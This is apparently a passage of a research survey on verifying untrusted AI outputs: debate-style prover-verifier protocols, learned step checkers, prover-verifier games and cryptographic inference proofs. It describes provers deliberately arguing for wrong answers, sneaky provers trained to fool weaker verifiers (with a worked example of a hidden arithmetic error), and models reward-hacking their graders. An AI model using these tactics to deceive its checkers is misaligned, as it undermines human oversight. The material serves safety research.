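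The verifier in this system runs no random tests, keeps no evidence value, and may accept an answer without asking any questions. It assumes the prover is defending an answer that the prover believes is right. The researchers therefore claim no soundness guarantee and instead measure whether accepted answers are more accurate than the others.

They used two sets of difficult questions. The first is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The second is 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers expert knowledge in many fields. In the table, "accepted" means accepted without a change of answer, and each pair lists the prover first.

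| Test and pair | Accuracy if accepted | Accuracy otherwise | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
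| HLE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| HLE, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

A third pair, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, got 40.0% of the HLE questions right overall. *Trust but Verify* reports that the pair's accepted answers were 4.3 points more accurate than the rest. Zhang and colleagues later reported that the records for this pair omit changes of answer, so nobody can calculate the difference from them.

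The accuracy of accepted answers can be a misleading measure of the verifier. For the Gemini pair on GPQA, it was 97.3%, mostly because the prover was strong. The prover gave only eight wrong first answers, and the verifier accepted three of them. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often this verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the 6.6-point lead of accepted answers over the remaining ones could be due to chance.

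On HLE, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. *Trust but Verify* suggests lack of knowledge as one possible explanation, since Haiku may have challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. The stronger GPT-5.5 and Gemini pair was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones but still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

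The results also vary with the set-up. For Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA, *Trust but Verify* reported 84.2% accuracy on the 77% of questions accepted, well below the September figure of 93.5% on 55% of questions. Requiring at least one challenge raised the 84.2% to 89.9%, on 65% of questions. A simpler method, asking Sonnet each question eight times and keeping only the unanimous answers, did about as well, with 91.5% accuracy on 72% of questions.

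### Provers told to defend a wrong answer

An honest prover's mistakes don't show what happens when a model tries to deceive the verifier, so Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to argue for a wrong one. The verifier, Haiku 4.5, was not told this and accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). In a second test, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 of 198 (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

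These rates cover only two sets of instructions, so Zhang and colleagues do not use them as a soundness bound. Their other results show that the true maximum could be well above 9%. When Sonnet answered in good faith, Haiku accepted 15% of its wrong answers on GPQA and 32% on HLE. A model's honest mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, where the verifier is also weak, whereas the deceptive tests used every GPQA question, including the easy ones. A deceptive model that could choose where to lie would lie mostly on hard questions.

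### Model graders under pressure

Developers often test a model grader by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels. A high score shows that the grader performs well on average on answers that weren't tailored to it, but gives little information about how it performs when the model under review responds with counterarguments.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that language models were more likely to side with a counterargument when it came as a user's reply to their own answer than when they saw both positions together. Models were also more easily persuaded when the reply included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. This matters for any system in which a prover answers a verifier's objections in turn.

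*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how often nine leading models changed their verdicts on tasks such as judging whether a text is harmful. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt altered 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted objections altered 25% to 71%, and a second model that argued for up to ten turns altered 62% to 91%. Where correct labels existed, most of the changes were from right to wrong.

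The researchers chose cases on which the graders were likely to be uncertain, so the rates for ordinary cases may be lower. Still, a grader's consistency when asked the same question again was a poor guide to how well it resisted persuasion. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine, but it was the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure.

A grader's error rate can also change with the model it grades. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that model graders tend to accept too much, though some reject too much. One grader that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Adding graders may help less than expected because their mistakes overlap. In another study in the survey, nine leading models used as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

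A grader's errors matter even more when its scores are used to train a model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders that scored answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. The weaker one agreed with a reference panel of models on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the stronger one on 92%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker grader improved for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gains by step 450 as it learned to exploit the grader's errors. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving when the run ended, so longer training might have exposed that grader's errors too.

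## Learned checkers for step-by-step reasoning

At NeurIPS 2025, Balcan and colleagues presented a theory of what a trained checker, such as a model grader, can guarantee and how much training data each guarantee requires. Their checkers read reasoning, which may be in ordinary language, one step at a time and look for the first faulty step.

### Candidates, traces and PAC learning

In this framework, a verifier receives the problem and all steps so far after each new step, and classifies the newest step as valid or invalid given the earlier ones. Its first rejection marks the first faulty step. If it rejects no steps, it accepts the whole solution, or trace.

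One possible use is the puzzle in which a farmer must take a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river. The boat holds the farmer and one of the three. If the farmer is absent, the fox eats the chicken and the chicken eats the corn. Each crossing is a step with four options, since the farmer can go alone or take one of the three.

The learner starts with a set H of candidate verifiers, such as different rules about what eats what, or different language models. It uses labelled examples to choose among them. The main theorems assume that one candidate is perfect.

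The theory belongs to probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. A random sample rarely determines a rule exactly, so PAC learning requires the learned rule to be only approximately correct, meaning that its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most ε. Because an unlucky sample can mislead the learner, this bound has to hold only with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of sample.

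### Simple verifiers

A simple verifier learns from random traces. Each has a label saying that it is correct or where its first fault is. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels, and Balcan and colleagues prove that the following number of traces is enough:

(1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this is 100 · (13.8 + 3.0), or about 1,700 traces. The proof adds up the chances that each bad candidate matches every label. A candidate wrong on at least 1% of traces matches the labels of 1,700 random traces with probability at most 0.99¹⁷⁰⁰, about one in 26 million. There are at most a million such candidates, so the chance that any of them matches every label is below 4%. A trillion candidates would need only about 1,400 more traces.

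The guarantee covers only traces from the same source as the training data. Suppose the river traces come from a solver that often leaves the chicken with the corn, and the first fault is leaving the fox with the chicken in only one trace in 10,000. A candidate checker that lacks the rule against leaving the fox with the chicken is wrong on 0.01% of these traces, a hundredth of the target error rate. It has an 84% chance of agreeing with all 1,700 labels, in which case the learner may choose it.

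A prover that picks its own trace can propose taking the corn across, returning alone, taking the fox across, returning alone, and finally taking the chicken across. The verifier accepts all five crossings, although the fox eats the chicken during the first. Correct solutions take at least seven crossings, so training that rewards short solutions would push the prover towards this invalid one. Retrying after each rejection could also lead the prover to it, because the verifier is fixed.

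### Trustable verifiers

A trustable verifier's guarantee must hold for any trace, regardless of who chose it. A reference solver, which Balcan and colleagues call a gold standard reasoner, supplies correct traces for each training problem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, the verifier must, on all but a fraction ε of problems, accept every trace the reference solver would give and reject every faulty one.

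If each problem has only a few correct traces, the learner can collect them all and generate the faulty examples itself. At each point along a correct trace, it lists every possible next step that doesn't continue a correct trace. The river puzzle has two seven-crossing solutions, which differ in whether the fox or the corn goes second. With four options at each point, these solutions yield 32 wrong steps. One is taking the corn first, which the candidate with no rule about foxes accepts, so this single problem is enough to eliminate it.

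These 32 examples cover every faulty trace for the puzzle, because each faulty trace must depart from the correct ones at one of these wrong steps. A verifier that rejects all 32 will therefore reject every faulty trace, however many times the prover retries.

This method requires a finite set of possible steps, because the learner must test each candidate checker on every incorrect step. In practice, the set must also be small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token sentences, far too many to list.

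The stronger guarantee needs at most as many problems as the simple one needs traces, so 1,700 problems are enough for a million candidates. But each problem must come with a complete set of correct solutions and all their wrong turns. For 1,700 problems like the river puzzle, that would mean about 54,000 faulty examples.

The guarantee still holds only on average over problems, so a prover that can influence which problems it gets may steer towards the few where the verifier accepts faulty traces.

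"Faulty" here also includes anything the reference solver would not write, even if it is valid. For example, the farmer could safely bring the chicken straight back after taking it across, but a trustable verifier must reject this move. It must also reject a valid proof that the reference solver would not produce.

A verifier this strict can be used to solve the problems it checks. If there is one reference solution, anyone can try each possible step until the verifier accepts one, then repeat for the next step. When there are few possible steps, the verifier is about as capable as a solver, which removes much of the reason for having an untrusted prover. Balcan and colleagues show that under a looser requirement, where the verifier only has to reject a faulty trace by its end, checking can be easy even when finding a solution is hard.

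### When problems have many correct solutions

For many problems, nobody can list all the correct solutions, so the learner may get just one random correct trace per problem and no faulty ones. Balcan and colleagues have the learner keep every candidate verifier that accepts all the examples, and accept a new trace only if all the kept candidates do. The perfect candidate is always among them, so the combined verifier never accepts a faulty trace on any problem.

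The learned checker may reject correct traces, and reducing these rejections takes far more data. For a checker that accepts 90% of correct traces on 99% of problems, with a million candidates and 95% confidence, the bound in the proof is about 690 million examples.

The theorem also shows that, in the worst case, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of candidates. Suppose each candidate forbids a different group of traces, and only one of these groups is faulty. A correct example rules out only the candidate that forbids its group. If the examples cover a quarter of the groups, a verifier that accepts at least half of the correct traces must still accept many groups with no examples, and one of these may be faulty.

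Some classes of verifiers are much easier to learn. Suppose a proof may use only some of 20 axioms, and the verifier has to learn which ones. There are about a million possible sets of permitted axioms, but the learner only needs to see the permitted axioms in use, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of possible sets.

### Counting two kinds of mistakes

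*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that traces come from a fixed source, because provers revise their answers in response to feedback. Traces arrive one at a time in any order, and an adversary may choose them. The verifier predicts the location of the first fault, an expert gives the correct answer, and the verifier learns from any mistake. The paper bounds the total number of mistakes, however long the sequence.

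It counts two kinds of mistake separately. In a soundness mistake, the verifier places the first fault too late or misses it, and so accepts a faulty step. In a completeness mistake, the verifier places the first fault too early, and so rejects a correct step. The distinction matters because a reasoner can try again after a wrong rejection but may build further steps on a fault the verifier accepted.

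If soundness mistakes and wrong rejections count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have agreed with the expert so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a million candidates allow at most 19 mistakes. A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake can accept a step only when all the remaining candidates accept it. Each wrong rejection may then eliminate only one candidate, so a million candidates allow up to 999,999 wrong rejections.

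Balcan and colleagues also analyse the cases in between, where the verifier may make a limited number of soundness mistakes. For a million candidates, their bounds are:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Total mistakes, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

These limits hold for every class of a million candidates, but the best possible trade-off varies from class to class. If exactly one of a million possible steps is faulty, a verifier that never risks accepting it may have to wrongly reject each of the other 999,999 steps once. A verifier that accepts every step until it meets the faulty one makes only one mistake. In river puzzles with unknown rules, caution adds few mistakes, because the verifier can accept only the moves it knows to be legal, and each wrong rejection reveals another legal move. In some infinite classes, the number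 of mistakes has no limit unless the verifier is allowed a certain number of soundness mistakes.

The right choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example with one faulty step, if accepting that step does as much harm as rejecting a thousand correct ones, taking the risk is better only if there are more than 1,001 possible steps.

A limit on the total number of mistakes doesn't restrict when they happen, so a hostile prover could save the one permitted soundness mistake for the claim where it does the most damage.

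### Turning a weak reasoner into a stronger one

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting each step right, given that the earlier steps are right. It gets a ten-step solution right about once in ten million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model can retry rejected steps before continuing, with up to 35 tries per step, it completes a correct solution more than 99% of the time.

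*Verify to Amplify* extends this to a learned verifier. A developer trains it as follows:

1. The reasoner works on random problems, and the current version of the verifier accepts or rejects each step it proposes.
2. An expert checks the verdicts and corrects the first wrong one, and the verifier updates.
3. The developer tests all the versions on fresh problems and keeps one that makes few mistakes of either kind.

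The finished system returns a solution, or "I don't know" if the reasoner runs out of tries. How often it returns a faulty solution depends on the limit on soundness mistakes. For example, one verifier in the table may make one soundness mistake and up to 1,413 completeness mistakes in training. If the developer aims for a combined error rate of 1%, the system returns a faulty solution on at most about 7 problems in a million. Most of its errors are unnecessary "I don't know" answers.

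In this example, the first round of training alone takes about 1.1 million problems, and the expert has to judge every step the reasoner proposes. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and a reference solver can supply them all, those solutions can replace the expert.

The reasoner must also have its 20% chance from every correct partial solution it reaches. A valid step into a dead end would break this condition, so the expert must reject such steps. Several reasoners can share the work, as long as at each step at least one of them has a good enough chance.

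The developer cannot save effort by training the verifier on recordings of the reasoner working with a perfect verifier. A learned verifier will sometimes reject a correct step, and the reasoner may respond with a kind of fault that never appears in the recordings. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a verifier trained this way either rejects correct steps in more than 4% of runs or accepts faulty ones much more often than a verifier trained on its own interactions with the reasoner.

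The low error rate holds only for problems like those in training and for the reasoner used in training. The reasoner may react to the verifier's verdicts, but how it reacts must not change. If the developer later trains the reasoner to get past the finished verifier, the guarantee no longer holds, which is one reason to train the two against each other instead.

### When no candidate is perfect

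A real set of candidates may not include a perfect verifier. For simple verifiers, Balcan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that the learned verifier's error rate will probably be at most ε above that of the best candidate. With a million candidates, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 350,000 traces instead of 1,700. If the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time, the learned verifier may be wrong 11% of the time. *Verify to Amplify* leaves open the corresponding question for online learning, including what happens when the expert makes mistakes.

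Sometimes no efficient checker can be reliable, however much data it learns from. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any model there can be another, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard but indistinguishable from the original's to any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model. The proof uses a specially constructed standard of harm and assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve.

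## Training a model and its checker against each other

A learned checker usually loses its guarantee once a developer trains a model to get past it. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train two neural networks against each other, a prover that argues for its claims and a weaker verifier that tries to judge them correctly. Unlike the fixed verifiers of self-proving models, this verifier has to learn which evidence to trust. The hope is that after the prover has tried other ways to convince it, the verifier will accept only reliable evidence.

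### Why the verifier has to move first

In the basic game, the answer to each question is yes or no. The prover sees the question and sends one message. The verifier reads both and gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each network tries to make its own loss small:

- The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer.
- The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the correct answer is.

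If the correct answer is yes, both networks gain from a good proof. If it is no, the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier.

A network chooses its strategy by fixing its weights. Anil and colleagues compared all eight orders in which the two networks can choose their strategies and the question can arrive.

| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier first, then the prover and the question in either order | The equilibria are exactly the sound and complete protocols |
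| Both networks at once, then the question | Sound and complete protocols are equilibria, but so are some useless ones |
| Prover, then verifier, then question | The prover gives no information |
| The question before the verifier chooses (four orders) | The verifier settles on the one answer it needs |

A verifier that chooses its weights after seeing the question can pick ones that always produce the right answer to it, without learning to check anything. If both networks choose their weights at the same time, the verifier may ignore all messages, and the prover then gains nothing by sending useful ones. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither network can do better by changing only its own weights.

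Suppose the prover moves first, and yes and no are equally likely. If the prover reveals the answer, the verifier becomes certain of yes for half of the questions and certain of no for the rest. If the prover always sends the same message, the verifier can only give yes a probability of one half each time. The average probability of yes is the same in both cases, but the prover's loss is logarithmic, so it is infinite wherever the verifier is certain of no. The prover therefore does better by always sending the same message.

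When the verifier moves first, the prover can study it and pick the best reply, as in the definition of soundness. A sound and complete verifier then has zero loss. Any other verifier either rejects some true claim whatever the prover sends or accepts some false claim when the prover finds the right message, so it would lower its loss by becoming sound and complete. The theorem assumes that the verifier can carry out a protocol that makes neither error.

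### Attacks on a frozen verifier

High accuracy during training doesn't show that a verifier is sound, because the verifier may have learned to recognize patterns specific to the prover it trained with. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier after training and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further, and they used a numerical optimizer to adjust the messages directly to maximize the verifier's score for "yes".

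In one task, each 10-by-10-pixel image contained a plus sign, and the prover always claimed that it was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus. If there was none, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier learned to reject these patches.

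Under both attacks, the verifier accepted every true claim. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimized messages. A second verifier, trained with a prover that was always trained to help it reach the right answer, also accepted every true claim but rejected none of the false ones. A cooperating prover and verifier can settle on a message that means "yes", which a dishonest prover can then send with a false claim. Anil and colleagues label the rejection rates "precision", but with equal numbers of true and false claims, a verifier that accepts every true one has a precision of at least 50%. The reported zero must therefore be the share of false claims rejected, which the paper elsewhere calls specificity.

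The 99% is a best case because the verifier's robustness fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues reported the best point from the best of four runs, as judged by this same attack. They also note that the optimizer may have missed some convincing false messages.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky prover

Three years later, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the game at OpenAI, using language models from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems with known answers. They wanted to improve legibility, meaning how easily a person or a weaker model can check a solution. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible.

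Each round of the game has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
2. The prover, a single model with two different prompts, plays either a helpful or a sneaky role. Reinforcement learning rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones.

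Both models start afresh in the next round, so only the verifier's examples carry over. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with a thousandth of the computation used for the prover.

One sneaky solution from a late round concerns two people who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution's only error is in the division, where it gives 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons and charges each person $100, when three gallons are enough and each person owes $75.

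One version of the reward gave a fixed penalty whenever an answer didn't fit the prover's role. The helpful and sneaky provers then developed different styles, and a very small model could tell which of them had written a solution. A verifier can score well on such examples by recognizing the prover instead of checking the mathematics. The version that worked best penalized every solution that scored below average, whether or not it fitted the role. With that version, the small model could barely tell the two provers apart by the last round.

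### Which cheating provers the verifier resisted

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as rejecting every incorrect solution from any prover "of the same model class" as the helpful one, so the definition doesn't cover larger provers. They test a weaker version, in which the verifier only has to resist provers that start from the same model and receive limited further training. "Incorrect" means that the final answer is wrong, so a faulty argument for a right answer counts as correct.

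To test the verifiers, the researchers froze them and trained new sneaky provers against them, using three rewards and up to 8,000 training steps. For two of the rewards, an attack counted as successful if 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third reward depended only on the verifier's score, and an attack using it counted as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

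After the initial round, no attack succeeded against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. Because the first criterion compares average scores, a verifier can withstand the attack and still give some wrong solutions high scores. The experiment therefore shows how much training an attacker needs but does not give a soundness error.

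The method also failed with the smallest and largest verifiers. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

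### Human graders and the legibility tax

The researchers also collected 15,983 judgments of solutions from 75 people, who had 45 seconds for each. As solutions from the model trained only for correct answers grew stranger, people judged them less accurately and more slowly. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and it solved substantially more problems than the original model.

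The researchers excluded four graders who did no better than chance. This is reasonable for comparing models, but an estimate of how often human reviewers miss errors would have to include them.

Kirchner and colleagues also report that sneaky solutions became harder for people to detect as training went on, which would mean that solutions that fool a small verifier tend to fool people too. This finding comes from an earlier pilot in which ten graders saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

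*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. The accuracy lost by training for legibility is called the "legibility tax".

### Translating a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could explain the solution. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver to get correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

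Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier moves first, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts that translator's solution whenever the answer is correct, and the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

They tested the method on 1,024 school mathematics problems. The solver and translator started from Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion.

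| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Using the translator almost eliminated the accuracy loss, with about one correct answer lost in the whole test. The design nearly guaranteed this, because the prompt gave the translator the solver's final answer and told it to finish with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that much of the ordinary game's accuracy loss could have arisen because its prover had to write a checkable solution without first working the problem out.

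Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check, and one of their examples gives reason to doubt it. The task is to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, with 42 lent yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator calculates 126 for today and then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but answers 126. Every calculation shown in both solutions is correct, so readers can tell which answer is right only by noticing that the addition is missing and doing it themselves.

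The theorem doesn't rule this out. Its proof relies on the existence of a perfect verifier, and so does the proof of a similar theorem by Kirchner and colleagues. A verifier that solved every problem itself and compared the final answers would satisfy both theorems without reading any arguments. The method is meant for verifiers that are too weak to solve the problems themselves, and neither theorem shows that a weak verifier can become sound.

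### More messages and more provers

In the games so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. In theory, this limits the verifier to problems in NP, those with short proofs. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day extend the game to longer conversations. Their framework covers any game in which the verifier's objective is to reach the right answer but it cannot do so alone, each prover could find that answer, and the provers' objectives differ from the verifier's. Each game's rules specify who can send messages to whom, and when.

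Existing protocols that fit this description include debate and the Merlin-Arthur classifier of Wäldchen and colleagues. In the Merlin-Arthur classifier, the verifier receives one piece of evidence without knowing whether a helpful or an unhelpful prover chose it. Hammond and Adam-Day introduce two main protocols.

| Protocol | Provers | Conversation | Problems it can decide in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
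| Original prover-verifier game | One | One message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | One helpful, one unhelpful | One message | MA |
| Debate | Two opponents | Many messages | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many messages | PSPACE |
| Two-prover version | Two that cannot talk to each other | Many messages | NEXP |

With two separated provers, the verifier can question each one and check their answers against each other. Other variants add networks that discourage the prover from revealing anything except the answer, which could make it harder to copy a model by questioning it. The last column describes ideal provers with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't predict what trained networks will achieve.

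Hammond and Adam-Day also examine the original theorem's assumption that the protocol is perfect. They call a protocol valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. They argue that when errors are possible, a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be a valid protocol. Their counterexample proves the first claim. It doesn't prove the second because it overlooks a better reply by the prover, but a simpler example does.

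Suppose that 10% of questions are rare, and the verifier picks one of two rules at random for each claim. The careless rule is right on common questions and wrong on rare ones. The cautious rule is right on rare questions and accepts or rejects with equal probability on common ones. A verifier that uses the careless rule a third of the time accepts every true claim with probability 2/3 and every false one with probability 1/3, so the protocol is valid. But the verifier's average loss is lowest when it uses the careless rule 80% of the time. It then accepts 80% of the false claims about rare questions and only 20% of the true ones.

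To avoid this, Hammond and Adam-Day replace the averages with worst cases, so the verifier's loss is its largest error on any true claim plus its largest error on any false one. They prove that a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier moving first. However, they set the tolerance so that the verifier counts as close enough to optimal when the two errors add up to less than 1, which is also the definition of validity. The theorem therefore mostly restates the goal as a game, and such a verifier still has to be found.

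### Graphs and buggy programs

The first experiment used 10,000 small graphs, each with about ten points. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs had the same structure, the opposite of the claim in the graph non-isomorphism protocol. It learned to do this almost perfectly with the neural interactive proof. Debate, the original game, and the two-prover version did not improve its performance.

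The task suits a conversation with one prover because the verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other. This strategy is impossible if the verifier can't send messages, and it is harder to learn with two provers. The protocol helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to learn how to use the prover's answers.

The second experiment was closer to practical use. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its description. GPT-4o-mini had also created the faulty programs by inserting subtle bugs into working ones, typically by changing about seven characters. The researchers trained both models for eight rounds on conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

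Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone, and the two new ones did best, improving accuracy by about 11%. To approximate the worst case, the researchers ran each test item ten times and counted the items the verifier got wrong every time. The two-prover version had the fewest such items. This test measures persistent failures only against the provers trained with the verifier.

Part of the protocols' advantage over the lone verifier came from a weakness in the lone verifier's training. The verifier initially rejected too many programs, and training it only on its correct verdicts reinforced this tendency. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose sharply. The same change raised accuracy for some protocols and lowered it for others, with little effect on their average. This simple change therefore gave the lone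 verifier much of the benefit that had seemed to come from the conversations. It also reduced persistent failures for every protocol, especially debate, which had not previously been among the leaders.

### From an equilibrium to a trained network

As in prover-estimator debate, the player that moves second, here the prover, should get more updates during training. Hammond and Adam-Day describe methods that do this but did not use them in their experiments. In a toy problem, Anil and colleagues instead updated the verifier five times as often as the prover. In their image experiments, they gave the prover up to 15 updates at a time once the verifier was doing well.

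In the main OpenAI experiment, each round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. More training might have produced better deceptions, so the verifier never learned from the best reply to its strategy. Stopping after too few rounds is also risky. The smaller verifier from round 2 helped train a more accurate and legible model, yet a new attacker could have defeated it within 8,000 steps. Anil and colleagues warn that systems deployed before they reach an equilibrium may behave unexpectedly.

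The trained verifier's average loss would not show a blind spot that no prover has found, because the blind spot adds almost nothing to that average. A later prover that finds it can exploit it repeatedly, as with any fixed checker.

Even the formal definition of soundness in the OpenAI experiment does not cover a prover stronger than the one the verifier was trained against. Suppose a company trains a verifier a hundredth of its prover's size, measured by training computation. That ratio withstood every attack after the initial round. If the next prover takes a hundred times as much computation to train, the same verifier is a ten-thousandth of its size. Training a verifier from the start failed at that ratio. A verifier that is already robust might resist attacks better, but the earlier attacks did not test this because they all used the weaker prover.

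Before relying on the verifier's verdicts, the company could freeze the verifier and train the new model to attack it. If the attack succeeded, the deceptive solutions could become examples for another round of training. If it failed, a longer or different attack might still work. Each round also produces a model that is good at deceiving the verifier, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such skills might carry over to manipulating people.

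Both the training and the attacks need problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which convincing solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on many subjects with known answers could produce models whose solutions are also legible in subjects without them. They used only one dataset, so they could not test this.

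## Checking which model produced an output

Training a model whose answers are easy to check helps customers only if that model handles their requests. Customers who use a model over the internet see only the text it returns. The provider could save money by substituting a smaller model, or a quantized copy that stores the weights less precisely. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the outputs were statistically incompatible with the original weights.

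Here, the untrusted party is whoever runs or trains the model, and they claim to have carried out a stated computation. Suppose a customer asks for the capital of Australia. If the advertised model answers "Sydney", a proof that it ran correctly is still valid, even though the answer is wrong. A sound check should reject the provider's claim to have used the advertised model if it secretly ran a cheaper one, even if the cheaper model correctly answered "Canberra".

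Customers can check for a substituted model without the provider's help by sending many questions and comparing the answers with the real model's. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents such an audit, which uses only the returned text. The audit can show that a service often uses the wrong model, but not which model wrote a particular reply. Proofs about single replies need the provider's cooperation.

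### Full cryptographic proofs

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without listing them. For each request, it proves that the model with these weights produced the reply from the prompt. The proof uses sumcheck and other methods from delegated computation.

Such a proof needs an exactly defined computation, which ordinary language models don't have. They use rounded arithmetic whose results vary with the hardware and with the other requests processed at the same time, and one changed token can change everything after it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic that fixes every rounding step. The proof also covers the random choice of tokens, using a seed the provider did not pick, because a provider that picked the seed could try many and return the reply it liked best.

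The calculations use a field of about 2³¹ elements. This is fast, but a prover could replace a correct intermediate value with a wrong one that has the same remainder. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on the size of every value.

For the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs about 6.4 cents. Across Solberg's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The client needs 19 seconds on one processor core to check the proof, while the provider needs about two seconds to run the model. Checking the proof therefore saves the client no time over running the model, but it requires neither the weights nor a graphics processor.

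The soundness error is about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, and the guarantee is computational. A cheating provider can make many attempts in private, because a hash of its own messages replaces the client's random draws. With 2⁸⁰ attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 2⁻²³, or one in eight million.

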